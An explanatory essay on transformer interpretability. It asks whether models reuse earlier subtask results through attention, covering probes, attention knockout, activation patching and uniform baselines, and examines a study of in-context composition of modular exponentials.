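# Whether transformers reuse earlier subtask results through attention

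## What it means for a transformer to reuse an earlier result

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence, such as a text, into a list of vectors and uses an operation called attention to move information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Many of the tasks people give these models have several steps, where the result of one step is used in the next.

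Suppose the task is to compute g(f(x)) for x = 4, where f(x) = x + 3 and g(y) = 2y. The first step gives 7 and the second gives 14. Each step is a subtask, and the two in sequence are the composite task. The 7 is an intermediate value because the second step uses it, but it isn't the final answer. A transformer might compute 7 at one place in the text and retrieve it later to double it. It might also compute 2x + 6 directly, without ever forming the 7. Both methods give the right answer for every x, so a perfect test score doesn't show which one the transformer used.

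Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which route it takes. Attention is the natural place to start, because it is the only component that carries information from one position in the text to another. Attention patterns are easy to plot, but interpreting them is much harder.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or symbols. The network replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and a stack of layers then updates all the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on other positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

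$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention part and $m$ the output of the MLP. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) The plus signs matter. A layer does not replace the vector at a position, it adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and they point out that whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

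### One attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel with separate weights. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The weight with which position $i$ reads position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

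and the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ the vector

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in each query and key vector. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the raw dot product has variance $d_k$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on a single position.

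The attention weights in a row are never negative and always sum to 1, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. The head collects a weighted average of the value vectors, which *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as interpolating between the values rather than extrapolating beyond them.

The table of all $A_{ij}$ for one head in one layer is its attention map. It shows only where the head reads, which is determined by the queries and keys. The values and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves, and Elhage and colleagues stress that this is separable from where it reads. A head can put 90% of its weight on a position and move almost nothing from it, because the value vector there is tiny. In practice, some heads do this with certain tokens when nothing in the text matches the query. Elhage and colleagues therefore also plot the weights multiplied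 by the length of the value vectors.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Code implements it by adding a matrix $M$ to the scores before the exponential, with 0 where reading is allowed and $-\infty$ where it is not. This makes the attention map lower triangular, so that, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a token "may read from the past and present, but not from the future." The vectors in an earlier part of the text are therefore the same whatever comes afterwards. If answering a later question requires a 7 from an earlier passage, the network must either have stored it there before the question or compute it afterwards.

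### A head reads what has accumulated, not the token

The $x$ in the formulas is the residual stream entering the layer. In layer 1, it is the token embedding, plus a positional encoding in many models. From layer 2 onwards, it also contains whatever earlier layers have added, including information their attention heads moved from other positions.

Elhage and colleagues found a clear example, the induction head, in small two-layer models. Suppose the text runs "A B … A". A head in layer 1 copies some information about the previous token to each position, so the position of B also carries "preceded by A". At the second A, a head in layer 2 matches this information, attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. The layer 2 head's attention map shows attention from the second A to B, but not that the match depended on the layer 1 head.

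The position of an equals sign may hold the result 7. Later positions may also attend to a visible "7" for some other reason, such as that it marks the end of a line.

### Feeding a result back

A later token can attend to an earlier block, meaning a contiguous run of tokens that belongs to one subtask, step or sentence. People sometimes describe this as the model feeding a result back into its own computation, but a higher layer cannot send its output to a lower layer within one forward pass (one run of the network over its input).

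Suppose the network produces the 7 at position 10 in layer 20. At position 30, only layers 21 and up can read it, even though position 30 comes later in the text and the computer may have finished processing position 10 long before. If only layer 12 has weights that can double a number, the network can't use them at position 30 to double that 7.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, treated this restriction as a defect and built a variant without it, the Feedback Transformer, in which every layer reads a memory that merges all layers at each earlier position. On a task that required following an agent through 100 random moves in a small grid, the standard transformer reached 68% accuracy and the variant 100%. On short programs with three changing variables, the standard transformer reached 33.7% and the variant 99.1%. Doubling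 the standard model from four layers to eight raised its accuracy only to 47.4%. These models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how well a large one can do, but the restriction holds for a standard transformer of any size.

A model can make a result from its top layer available to its lower layers by writing the result out as a token. As Vaswani and colleagues describe, a model that generates text takes each symbol it has produced as input for the next. Once the model has written "7", that token enters at the bottom layer and every layer can use it. This requires an extra token and loses any information in the top-layer vector that the token does not express.

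### Three things a network can reuse

The most visible is a printed output. The text contains "7" and a later position reads it.

An inferred rule or parameter is harder to see. If a prompt lists the pairs 1 → 4, 2 → 5 and 6 → 9, the rule is "add 3", but no token in the prompt says so. To apply the rule to a new number, the model must have the 3 available at a later position, and none of the earlier outputs can replace it. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of reuse in an experiment where examples of two simple exponential functions precede examples of their composition.

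A transformer can also reuse the weights that compute a result without reusing the result itself. Vaswani and colleagues note that the feed-forward weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer. A network that can add 3 in layer 5 at position 10 can therefore also add 3 in layer 5 at position 30, with no attention between the two positions. The internal vectors at the two positions may look much alike, but the network has done the addition separately at each. Within a single position, layer 5 runs only once. If f adds 3, computing f(f(x)) there without outputting any intermediate tokens requires a second copy of the adding machinery in a later layer.

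Re-running machinery is a good way to solve a composite task, but it isn't retrieval of an earlier result. People who report "reuse" do not always make clear which of the three they have found.

### The block score and its baseline

An attention map for a long text has far too many entries to read one by one, so researchers add them up by block. For a query block $Q$ (the tokens that read) and a key block $K$ (the tokens they read from), the block score is

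$$S(Q,K) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in K} A_{ij} .$$

The inner sum is the share of position $i$'s attention that falls in $K$. The outer sum averages this share over the tokens of $Q$. Attention is block-structured when the tokens of one block attend mainly to particular other blocks, so that the attention map forms rectangles along the block boundaries.

A score of 0.80 on earlier blocks sounds like a lot. Take a context of 48 tokens in three equal blocks of 16, a layout that Lee and colleagues used, and a head that ignores content and spreads its weight evenly over every token it can see. Position $i$ then gives each visible token $1/i$. For a position in the third block, 32 of the visible tokens belong to the first two blocks, so the share on those blocks is $32/i$. It falls from 0.97 at position 33 to 0.67 at position 48, with a mean of

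$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=33}^{48}\frac{32}{i} \approx 0.80 .$$

This is the uniform baseline. The same calculation for every pair of blocks gives:

| Query block | On block 1 | On block 2 | On block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Block 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | – |
| Block 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A raw weight of 80% on earlier blocks is therefore no evidence of reuse, because the mask and the block sizes produce it by themselves. A score of 0.70 from the third block to the second would be more interesting, since the baseline there is 0.40. For methods that trace attention through several layers, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) likewise warns that early tokens in a masked model naturally draw more attention, and recommends first normalising for how much each position can see.

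Heads in an untrained network spread their attention almost evenly. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that with random initial weights, the expected attention from the token at position $i$ to each token visible to it is about $1/i$, and that stacking such layers favours the start of the text even more. If residual connections are ignored, a point at relative position $x$ has an influence on the last token proportional to $\ln(1/x)$ after two layers. The first third of a long text therefore has about 70% of the influence, and the last third about 6%.

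Beating the uniform baseline is not enough either, because a head can attend by position regardless of content. A head that always attends to the first token of the text would score 1.00 from the third block to the earlier ones without retrieving a result. A head that always attends to the previous token would also retrieve no result, but it would score only 0.06, because only the first of the block's 16 tokens follows a token in an earlier block. Averaging attention maps over inputs or heads adds other distortions.

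*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute over whether attention explains a model's behaviour back to 2019, soon after plots of attention became popular. Elhage and colleagues take a middle position that seems right. They argue that the attention pattern of a head acting alone can be read fairly directly, but that this reading becomes misleading when heads build on one another, as in the induction example.

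### What each test can establish

A **control model** is a second network that differs from the first in one respect, usually its training data. If the block pattern appears in only one of them, the mask and the architecture cannot be the whole cause, but the comparison doesn't show what the pattern does. Chowdhury compared a trained language model with the same architecture at random weights, on texts joined from unrelated 300-token excerpts, and measured how strongly each input position influenced the final vector. Influence spiked sharply at the joins only in the trained model, so training had clearly produced structure aligned with the blocks. But because the excerpts were unrelated, there was no earlier result to reuse.

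**A linear probe** is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the intermediate value, from the vectors at a given layer and position. If it succeeds on fresh inputs, the vectors contain that information in a simple form, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode properties incidentally. Its probes recovered a property well above chance even when that property was random noise with no bearing on the task. In the running example, f(x) is x plus a constant, so a linear regression will recover the 7 wherever the network has stored the 4 linearly, even if the network computes 2x + 6 directly and never computes the 7.

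A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the vectors. The usual safeguard is to train a second probe on randomised labels and measure how much better the original probe does. A probe's failure is also weak evidence because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point.

**Attention knockout** intervenes on attention instead of only observing it. Geva and colleagues set the mask entry for chosen pairs of positions to $-\infty$ in every head, over a window of neighbouring layers, and measured the change in the model's prediction. Their models completed factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject of the sentence in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the original answer by up to 60%. The method tests where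 information travels but doesn't locate where the network stores it.

Blocking attention links can have unintended effects. The weights must still sum to 1, so every remaining weight grows by the same factor, which *WISH* (2026) derives as $1/(1 - \text{removed share})$. For the evenly spreading head above, cutting the third block off from the first two triples each remaining weight at position 48. At position 33, it raises the weight of the token on itself from 0.03 to 1. An answer may then change because the head delivers an unfamiliar mixture, not because a needed value is missing. For this reason, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also blocks other kinds of links in the same layers as a control. Blocking attention to the first token can also do harm, since many heads attend to it by default, and the ablation in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) leaves attention to the first and current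 tokens in place to keep the model functioning reasonably.

Even if the third block is prevented from reading the first, it can still get information from it through the second, which has read the first. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) cuts links in more than one layer to limit this leakage, though information can still pass through intermediate tokens.

**Activation patching** replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with a vector from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher saves the vectors from the first run, overwrites a chosen vector in the second with its saved counterpart, and observes how the output changes. Inserting vectors from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour.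 Inserting corrupted vectors into a correct run tests whether the original vectors were necessary.

Restoring a component and damaging it test different things. Restoring one component doesn't recover the answer if the model needs two at once, and damaging one has no effect if either is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the usual one; in one case they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A patching result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

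A probe can decode an intermediate value at positions where patching has no effect on the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small model that passes through six unprinted "thought" positions before it answers. They could decode an intermediate value at all six. But when they corrupted an input used to compute that value and patched in vectors from a correct run, the answers recovered only when they patched positions at the start of the thought sequence.

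Changing an earlier result in the input can test whether a model reuses it, without access to the inside of the network. Suppose a text says x = 4 and f(x) = 7, then asks for 2f(x), and we change the 7 to a 9 but leave the 4 alone. If the model answers 18, it has used the printed result. If it still answers 14, it has either recomputed f(x) or never depended on the printed value. The test doesn't show how the 9 reached the answer. A nonsensical answer is weak evidence either way, because texts that contradict themselves may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

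### What a claim of reuse requires

Together, these tests can support the claim that the earlier block contains the result, that the later block reads it from there, and that changing it changes the answer accordingly, though no single test is enough. Probes with controls give evidence that the result is present. Knockout gives evidence that the later block reads it, as does path patching, a version of patching in which the replaced vector reaches only one chosen component. An attention map that beats a sensible baseline indicates which heads to test. Showing that the answer changes accordingly requires patching or changed inputs.

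If a transformer reuses an earlier result, changing that result should change the answer to match. Merely damaging the answer is weaker evidence, because disturbing almost any component enough will do that. Suppose the task is to double f(x), and f(x) is 7. If the network fetches f(x), replacing the internal 7 with a 9 should change the answer from 14 to 18, not just to something other than 14. If f is a rule the network has inferred, replacing "add 3" with "add 5" should also give 18 when x is 4.

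The replacement also has to leave x unchanged, because an earlier block that holds the 7 will usually hold the 4 as well. A network that computes 2x + 6 would pass the probe, because the 7 is a linear function of the 4. It would also fail under knockout, like a network that reuses the 7, because it needs the 4 from the same block. The two networks give different answers only when the 7 changes and the 4 does not.

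## A two-step exponential learned from examples in the prompt

In the running example, adding 3 and doubling were fixed rules that a network could learn during training. Lee and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the rules change with every prompt. Each prompt gives examples of two simple functions, one after the other, and the model must then compute their composition. It has to infer the functions from the examples, without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

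The arithmetic makes this task unusually good for studying reuse, because a model that uses a printed answer from the first block as input to the next step gets the wrong result. To get the right result, it has to retrieve the rule that produced the answers.

### The task and a worked example

All the arithmetic is modular: $n \bmod 59$ means the remainder after dividing $n$ by 59. A prompt consists of pairs of numbers, an input $x$ and an answer $y$, and each number is one token. Two hidden parameters, $a$ and $b$, determine the answers in three blocks:

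| Block | Answer to $x$ |
|---|---|
| a-block | $a^x \bmod 59$ |
| b-block | $b^x \bmod 59$ |
| Composite block | $b^{a^x} \bmod 59$ |

With $a = 2$ and $b = 6$, the a-block might contain the pairs 3 → 8 and 5 → 32, and the b-block might contain 2 → 36 and 3 → 39. If the query in the composite block is $x = 7$, the correct answer is $6^{2^7} \bmod 59 = 6^{128} \bmod 59 = 51$. In the a-block, an input of 7 would give $2^7 \bmod 59 = 128 \bmod 59 = 10$, but using this 10 as the exponent in the next step would give the wrong answer, $6^{10} \bmod 59 = 26$.

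The reason is Fermat's little theorem. For any $b$ from 1 to 58, $b^{58}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59, so the powers of $b$ repeat every 58 steps. What matters about the exponent is therefore its remainder after division by 58, not 59:

$$b^{a^x} \bmod 59 = b^{(a^x \bmod 58)} \bmod 59 .$$

The composite task needs $128 \bmod 58 = 12$, which gives $6^{12} \bmod 59 = 51$. To get the 12, the model needs $a = 2$ or something equivalent, and it can't use the printed 10 instead.

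The printed 10 would usually be missing anyway, because an a-block of ten pairs would include the input 7, one of 59 possible inputs, at most about one time in six.

The b-block is different because the model can use its printed answers directly. If the block contains the pair 12 → 51, a model that has worked out the exponent 12 can copy the 51. Without that pair, the model could still compute the answer from another one. Since $6^{12} = (6^3)^4$, the printed answer 39 for $x = 3$ gives $39^4 \bmod 59 = 51$, so the model doesn't need to form $b$.

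Small transformers do learn shortcuts like this. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a forerunner of this task, where the answer to a pair of inputs is $ax + by \bmod 29$ and $a$ and $b$ are hidden. With around ten examples in the prompt, their four-layer model behaved as if it multiplied earlier inputs by factors that made them add up to the new input, then combined the earlier answers with the same factors. This gives the right answer without solving for $a$ and $b$. In the double exponential, the same trick could replace $b$ but not $a$, because multiplying printed answers from the a-block only gives more values mod 59, and the exponent has to be right mod 58.

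Lee and colleagues are inconsistent about this modulus. Their main text and an appendix caption give $a^x \bmod 58$ as the intermediate value, but the appendix passage just before that caption says they tried to decode $a^x \bmod 59$ in the composite block. This is probably a slip, but if they did look for the value mod 59, finding it would show only that the model computes a number that isn't needed for the composite task.

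### Training with and without the subtasks

The models are small, each with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer, and a residual stream of 128 components. A sequence holds 48 tokens, or 24 pairs. During training the model predicts every answer in the sequence.

Lee and colleagues drew $a$ and $b$ from the 28 primitive roots of 59, the numbers whose powers modulo 59 run through every value from 1 to 58. This gives at most 784 combinations of $a$ and $b$. The researchers trained on 80% of the combinations and tested on the rest. Every value of $a$ and every value of $b$ occurs in training. A model can therefore memorise the powers of 2 and the powers of 6, but if 2 and 6 are a held-out combination, it can't have memorised their composite function.

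They call the ordered prompt an in-context curriculum and describe each version by the number of pairs in its three blocks. They trained separate models on curricula of 11-11-2, 10-10-4, 8-8-8, 6-6-12 and 4-4-16. Each curriculum has 24 pairs in total, so a longer composite block means fewer examples of each subtask.

The control, called the vanilla model, trains on sequences of 24 composite pairs and on separate sequences of single exponentials, so no sequence contains both a subtask and the composite task. In the curriculum models, the composite block always contributes a third of the total loss, however many pairs it has, and the vanilla model trains on two single-exponential sequences for every composite one. Both kinds of model therefore train on the same individual problems with the same emphasis, and differ mainly in which problems share a prompt. The researchers also trained the vanilla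 model for longer, on up to 300 million sequences instead of 200 million, to make sure it had stopped improving. Any effect of this on the comparison should favour the vanilla model.

### Answering before any composite example

The first query in the composite block comes before the prompt has shown any composite examples. A correct answer to it is called zero-shot, although the prompt has already given many examples of the subtasks. Lee and colleagues counted errors at every position over 2,000 sequences with held-out combinations and averaged the results over two training runs.

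The curriculum models already did well on the zero-shot query, making fewer errors than the vanilla model made at the same position in its own sequences. In the 10-10-4 layout, the vanilla model had by then seen 20 examples of the same task it was tested on. The paper plots these results as error counts and doesn't give an exact zero-shot accuracy.

The vanilla model's errors fell gradually over the prompt and then levelled off, with some remaining even after many examples. By then the model had all the information it needed but still could not always compute the answer from it. Because of the arithmetic of 59, one composite example narrows the 784 combinations to at most 28, and two more usually leave only one.

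In the zero-shot case, the only tokens in the prompt that depend on $a$ are the answers in the a-block. So if the model answers correctly for a new combination, attention must have carried information about $a$ from the a-block to the composite query, perhaps in stages through other positions. The same goes for $b$ and the b-block. We can infer this from the model's behaviour and architecture without looking at attention maps.

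It remains unclear in what form the information travels. The model might reuse an earlier result by inferring $a$ within the a-block, storing it there and fetching it later. It might instead fetch the raw pairs, such as 3 → 8, and infer $a$ again at the composite query, which would not be reuse.

The benefit of the curriculum also depends on the modulus. Every curriculum reduced errors when the researchers replaced 59 with 37, but only the 11-11-2 curriculum did with 41. With fewer than 11 pairs per subtask, the model never learned the single exponentials mod 41 properly, so it had no reliable subtask results to compose.

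We also shouldn't expect subtask examples to help a model that has never trained on prompts arranged this way. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave twelve pretrained language models shuffled examples of two simple word or number tasks and of their composition. The models usually did worse with more subtask examples, though more composite examples helped. The average accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter model fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each subtask rose from 2 to 30. Models often carried out only one of the two steps. Lee and colleagues' setting was much more favorable, because they trained their models on millions of prompts in which the subtasks always came first and always mattered.

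### Reading the intermediate values

Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors in each layer of the models. They used 1,000 sequences with unseen combinations, 800 to train the probes and 200 to test them. In the composite block, they tried to decode $a^x \bmod 58$, the parameter $b$ and the final answer.

In both kinds of model, probes could decode the final answer almost perfectly from the last layer, which is unsurprising given how often the models are right. The other two values were both highly decodable throughout the composite block in the 10-10-4 curriculum model, including at the zero-shot query, but much less so in the vanilla model. In a control with shuffled labels, the probes' accuracy fell to almost zero.

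This is better evidence than a probe gives in the running example, where the intermediate value was $x + 3$. Here $a^x \bmod 58$ varies irregularly with $x$, and no simple linear function of $a$ and $x$ produces it. If a linear probe can recover it, the network has very likely done the exponentiation itself. The vanilla model is a useful comparison because it also solves most composite problems, so the intermediate value doesn't become readable in every network that can solve these problems.

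The two intermediate values were easiest to decode in layers 5 and 6, not in the last layer. One would expect this order if the network first computes the exponent and then uses the remaining layers to raise $b$ to it.

But none of these probes tries to decode $a$, the value the model has to carry over from the a-block to reuse its earlier result. In the a-block, they target $a^x \bmod 59$, which is the answer the model is about to give. In the composite block, they target $a^x \bmod 58$, which the model can only have computed after it obtained $a$ or something like it. The evidence for $b$ is more direct, because the researchers decoded $b$ itself in both the b-block and the composite block. But that result is equally consistent with the composite query fetching $b$ and with it fetching raw pairs from the b-block and inferring $b$ again.

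A claim of reuse requires evidence that the earlier block contains the result, that the later block reads it from there, and that changing it changes the answer to match. The probes address only the first requirement, and they meet it directly for $b$ but only indirectly for $a$.

### How to read the attention maps

Lee and colleagues also plotted attention maps for selected heads in layers 4 to 7, averaged over 2,000 test sequences. In the vanilla model, the maps vary smoothly, with no visible blocks. In the curriculum models, some heads, such as heads 0 and 3 in layer 6 of the 8-8-8 model, attend from the composite block to the subtask blocks, and the edges of the pattern line up with the block boundaries.

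The figure is easy to misread because its caption, taken literally, describes attention that the causal mask forbids. According to the caption, the horizontal axis gives the position a head attends from and the vertical axis gives the position it attends to. The caption describes the two heads in layer 6 as attending "from each subtask to the last compositional task block," which would mean that tokens in the subtask blocks attend to tokens that come after them.

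In the 8-8-8 layout, the a-block occupies tokens 1 to 16, the b-block tokens 17 to 32 and the composite block tokens 33 to 48. Because of the mask, any rectangle in the map that joins the composite block to a subtask block must show composite tokens attending to subtask tokens. With the axes as labelled, it covers 33 to 48 horizontally and some part of 1 to 32 vertically. If it appears on the other side of the diagonal, the axis labels are swapped, but the direction of attention is the same. The appendix correctly describes the pattern as attention from the composite block to the curriculum blocks. The caption makes sense if "from" and "to" refer to the flow of information, which runs opposite to the direction of attention.

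The comparison with the vanilla model shows little more than that the blocks depend on the training data. A vanilla sequence contains only one task, so its heads have no task boundaries to respond to. A head that had learned only to detect where a new task begins, and carried no information about $a$ or $b$, would also show blocks in one model and not the other.

The paper reports no block scores, so we can't compare the pattern with the uniform baseline. The maps also show only selected heads.

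In this task, averaging also makes it hard to tell a head that copies a printed answer from one that gathers information from the whole b-block. A head in the composite block could copy the answer by attending to the pair in the b-block whose input equals the exponent. It would attend sharply to a single pair in each prompt, but the pair's position varies, so the average over 2,000 prompts would be an even rectangle. A head that always attended to the whole b-block, perhaps to obtain $b$, would produce much the same picture.

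The layers also suggest that the heads with the clearest blocks may not be the ones that fetch $a$. A head that delivers $a$ has to act before the network computes $a^x \bmod 58$, which is easiest to decode in layers 5 and 6 of the 10-10-4 model. Attention runs before the MLP within each layer, so a head in layer 6 would deliver $a$ only just in time. It would have more time to deliver $b$, which the network needs later. This is a loose comparison between two different models.

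He and colleagues found a similar contrast in their task. Heads had regular attention maps in models that generalised to new values of $a$ and $b$, but this regularity broke down in models that had trained on fewer tasks and did not generalise. That makes it more likely that structured attention is related to solving such problems. Like the earlier evidence, though, it doesn't establish what any head contributes.

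### Prompts that contradict themselves

Lee and colleagues came closest to a causal test in their "mismatch experiment". They built prompts whose subtask blocks used one pair of parameters, $a$ and $b$, while the composite block used another pair, $a'$ and $b'$. A model that depends on the subtask blocks should fail on these prompts, while a model that learns the composite task from composite examples should recover as those examples accumulate.

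The 11-11-2, 10-10-4 and 8-8-8 models failed and did not improve as the composite block went on. The 6-6-12 and 4-4-16 models improved slightly, and the 4-4-16 model began improving after a single composite example. The 8-8-8 model had not improved after seven, so the longer block's extra examples don't fully explain the difference.

The failures at the zero-shot query are uninformative because any model would fail there. Up to that point, a mismatched prompt looks identical to a normal one. With $a = 2$ and $b = 6$ in the subtask blocks, a perfect reasoner asked about $x = 7$ should answer 51, but the experimenters would mark it wrong because they intended other parameters. The informative queries come later, after the prompt includes composite examples that are inconsistent with the subtask blocks. The 11-11-2 curriculum has only one such query, and the 10-10-4 curriculum has only three.

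Persistent failure on the later queries shows that these models can't ignore the subtask blocks, which is fairly strong behavioural evidence that the blocks influence the answers. It doesn't meet the third requirement, though, because the paper reports how often the models were wrong about the new parameters but not what they answered instead. If the 10-10-4 model kept answering 51 at $x = 7$, and kept giving the answers implied by the old parameters at every other input, that would be good evidence that it was applying the $a$ and $b$ from the subtask blocks. If its answers were scattered, the cause might be that it had never seen a contradictory prompt in training and mixed two incompatible sources of information. Counting the answers that match the old parameters would distinguish these cases without access to the network's internals.

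The experiment also changes both parameters at once. Changing only $a$ would show whether the models depend on the a-block specifically. This dependence is more interesting because only the a-block's printed answers are useless for the composite task.

### Two strategies in one network

The partial recovery of the 4-4-16 model suggests that it can solve the composite task either by composing the subtasks or by learning the composite function from composite examples, as the vanilla model does. Several other observations fit this explanation.

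On normal prompts, most curriculum models made roughly the same number of errors throughout the composite block. The 4-4-16 model kept improving as composite examples accumulated, although the prompt gave it no further information about the subtasks. The probe results changed along with the errors. In the 6-6-12 and 4-4-16 models, the intermediate values were highly decodable at the zero-shot query, but decodability then fell to about the same low level as in the vanilla model. In the 10-10-4 and 8-8-8 models, the values stayed decodable across the whole block, more so in the 10-10-4 model, which had the shorter composite block. Lee and colleagues conclude that models fall along a spectrum between the two strategies.

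At the zero-shot query, the model has to compose because there are no composite examples to learn from. After a few examples, either strategy can work. A 4-4-16 model seems to compose once and then mostly switch to learning from the composite examples. This switch is inferred from probe results, and the inference could be wrong because the model might keep composing but store the intermediate values in a form that linear probes can't detect.

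The order of learning during training supports the same conclusion. The 4-4-16 model learned to solve the composite task from composite examples before it learned the subtasks. At that stage, probes could decode its answers late in the composite block but not the intermediate values. Soon after it learned the subtasks, its zero-shot loss fell sharply and the intermediate values became decodable at the start of the composite block. The 10-10-4 model learned the subtasks first. Its loss on the composite task then dropped at the first and last queries at almost the same time, as one would expect if the model used a single new ability throughout the block.

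Part of the explanation may be that the curricula reward composition to different degrees. The zero-shot query makes up one in four composite queries in the 10-10-4 curriculum, but only one in sixteen in the 4-4-16 curriculum. A 4-4-16 model that never composes can still get most of its composite answers right, so it has less to gain from learning to compose. Lee and colleagues also note that a 10-10-4 prompt contains more subtask examples, so the model learns the subtasks sooner.

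He and colleagues also saw a shift within a single trained network. When the prompt contained only one or two examples, their four-layer model solved a new problem correctly mainly when the problem's inputs were a multiple of an earlier example's inputs, which let it scale that example's answer. With more examples, it switched to combining several of them. Their two-layer model never made this switch.

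Averaging attention over a block can hide mixed strategies. An attention map for the whole composite block of a 4-4-16 model would combine one zero-shot query, which has to read the subtask blocks, with fifteen later queries that may hardly use them. A faint rectangle in that map could mean that the model composes weakly at every query or strongly at only one. The zero-shot query alone is the right place to test for reuse.

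### A knockout and a patch that would test the route

Lee and colleagues call their evidence about the mechanism correlational and say that analysis such as path patching is still needed. They do not seem to have published a later version with such tests. ML Anthology's publication list for the first author, Jin Hwa Lee, runs into 2026 but includes only a workshop version of the paper, from ICLR 2025, and that version's abstract mentions no interventions.

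Such experiments are feasible, since researchers have done similar ones on much larger models. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where a language model has to infer that it should add an extra 1. They replaced the outputs of six heads with outputs from a run on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time, as the replacement implied. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

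Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that add a hidden number $k$ to each input in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*. In one 8-billion-parameter model, they found three heads that carry most of the information about $k$. When they replaced each head's output with its average over all values of $k$, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three other important heads, accuracy almost always stayed at 86% or above. Averaging is gentler than setting an output to zero because it keeps the head's usual signal and removes only what is specific to $k$.

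The double-exponential experiment described here is a proposal and has not been published. It uses the 10-10-4 model and its zero-shot query. The a-block occupies tokens 1 to 20, the b-block occupies tokens 21 to 40, and the first composite input is token 41. The model has to produce the answer from the vector at that token.

The knockout would stop token 41 from attending to the a-block. If the model reads $a$ directly from there, zero-shot accuracy should fall sharply. If accuracy stays high, $a$ may have reached token 41 through the b-block, so a further run should also stop the b-block from attending to the a-block. Because removing attention links increases the remaining weights, it would be useful to probe for $b$ at token 41, where it should still be readable if the knockout removes only $a$.

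Running the knockout at different layers would help separate the two accounts that the probes could not. If $a$ is computed from the raw pairs at token 41, that token needs access to the a-block in the early layers, before the computation. If an already computed $a$ is copied to token 41, a knockout in the early layers should do little harm and one in the middle layers should do a lot.

The patch would use two prompts that the model answers correctly, one with $a = 2$ and one with $a = 8$. Both have the same inputs and $b = 6$. At $x = 7$, the answer for $a = 2$ is 51. For $a = 8$, the exponent is $8^7 \bmod 58 = 46$, and the answer is $6^{46} \bmod 59 = 22$. We would run the $a = 8$ prompt, save what the candidate heads read from the a-block at token 41, and insert it into the $a = 2$ run. Everything else, including the query's own 7, would stay the same.

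Unlike in the running example, the parameter comes from the earlier block and the input $x$ from the query, so we can change one without touching the other. The possible outcomes are also easy to tell apart:

| Answer after the patch | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 51 | The patched heads carry nothing about $a$ that the answer depends on, or other heads supply it as well |
| 22 | The heads carry $a$, or enough information to infer it |
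| 41 | The model uses $8^7 \bmod 59 = 56$, the value the a-block would print, as its exponent |
| Anything else | The patch has damaged the computation or changed it only in part |

A model can give 22 by accident on a single input, so the test should cover many inputs and many pairs of parameters, and measure how often the answer changes to the one that the new $a$ implies.

Patching the keys and values separately would also help, since keys affect where the heads attend and values determine what they copy. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in pretrained language models that infer a task from examples. It found that both could matter, and that a large part of the benefit of letting examples influence one another came from better-directed attention. In the double exponential, if the model reuses $a$, replacing the values alone should be enough to turn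 51 into 22, because the a-block is in the same place in both prompts and the heads should not need to attend anywhere new.

If the answer were 22, we still couldn't tell whether the heads carried the inferred parameter or the raw pairs, because the pairs in the $a = 8$ prompt also differ from those in the $a = 2$ prompt. To distinguish these possibilities, we could end the a-block in both prompts with the pair 29 → 58. This pair is correct in every a-block, and so gives no information about $a$, because $a^{29} \bmod 59 = 58$ for every primitive root $a$ of 59. We would then patch only the vectors at the pair's two tokens, while stopping token 41 from attending to the rest of the a-block.

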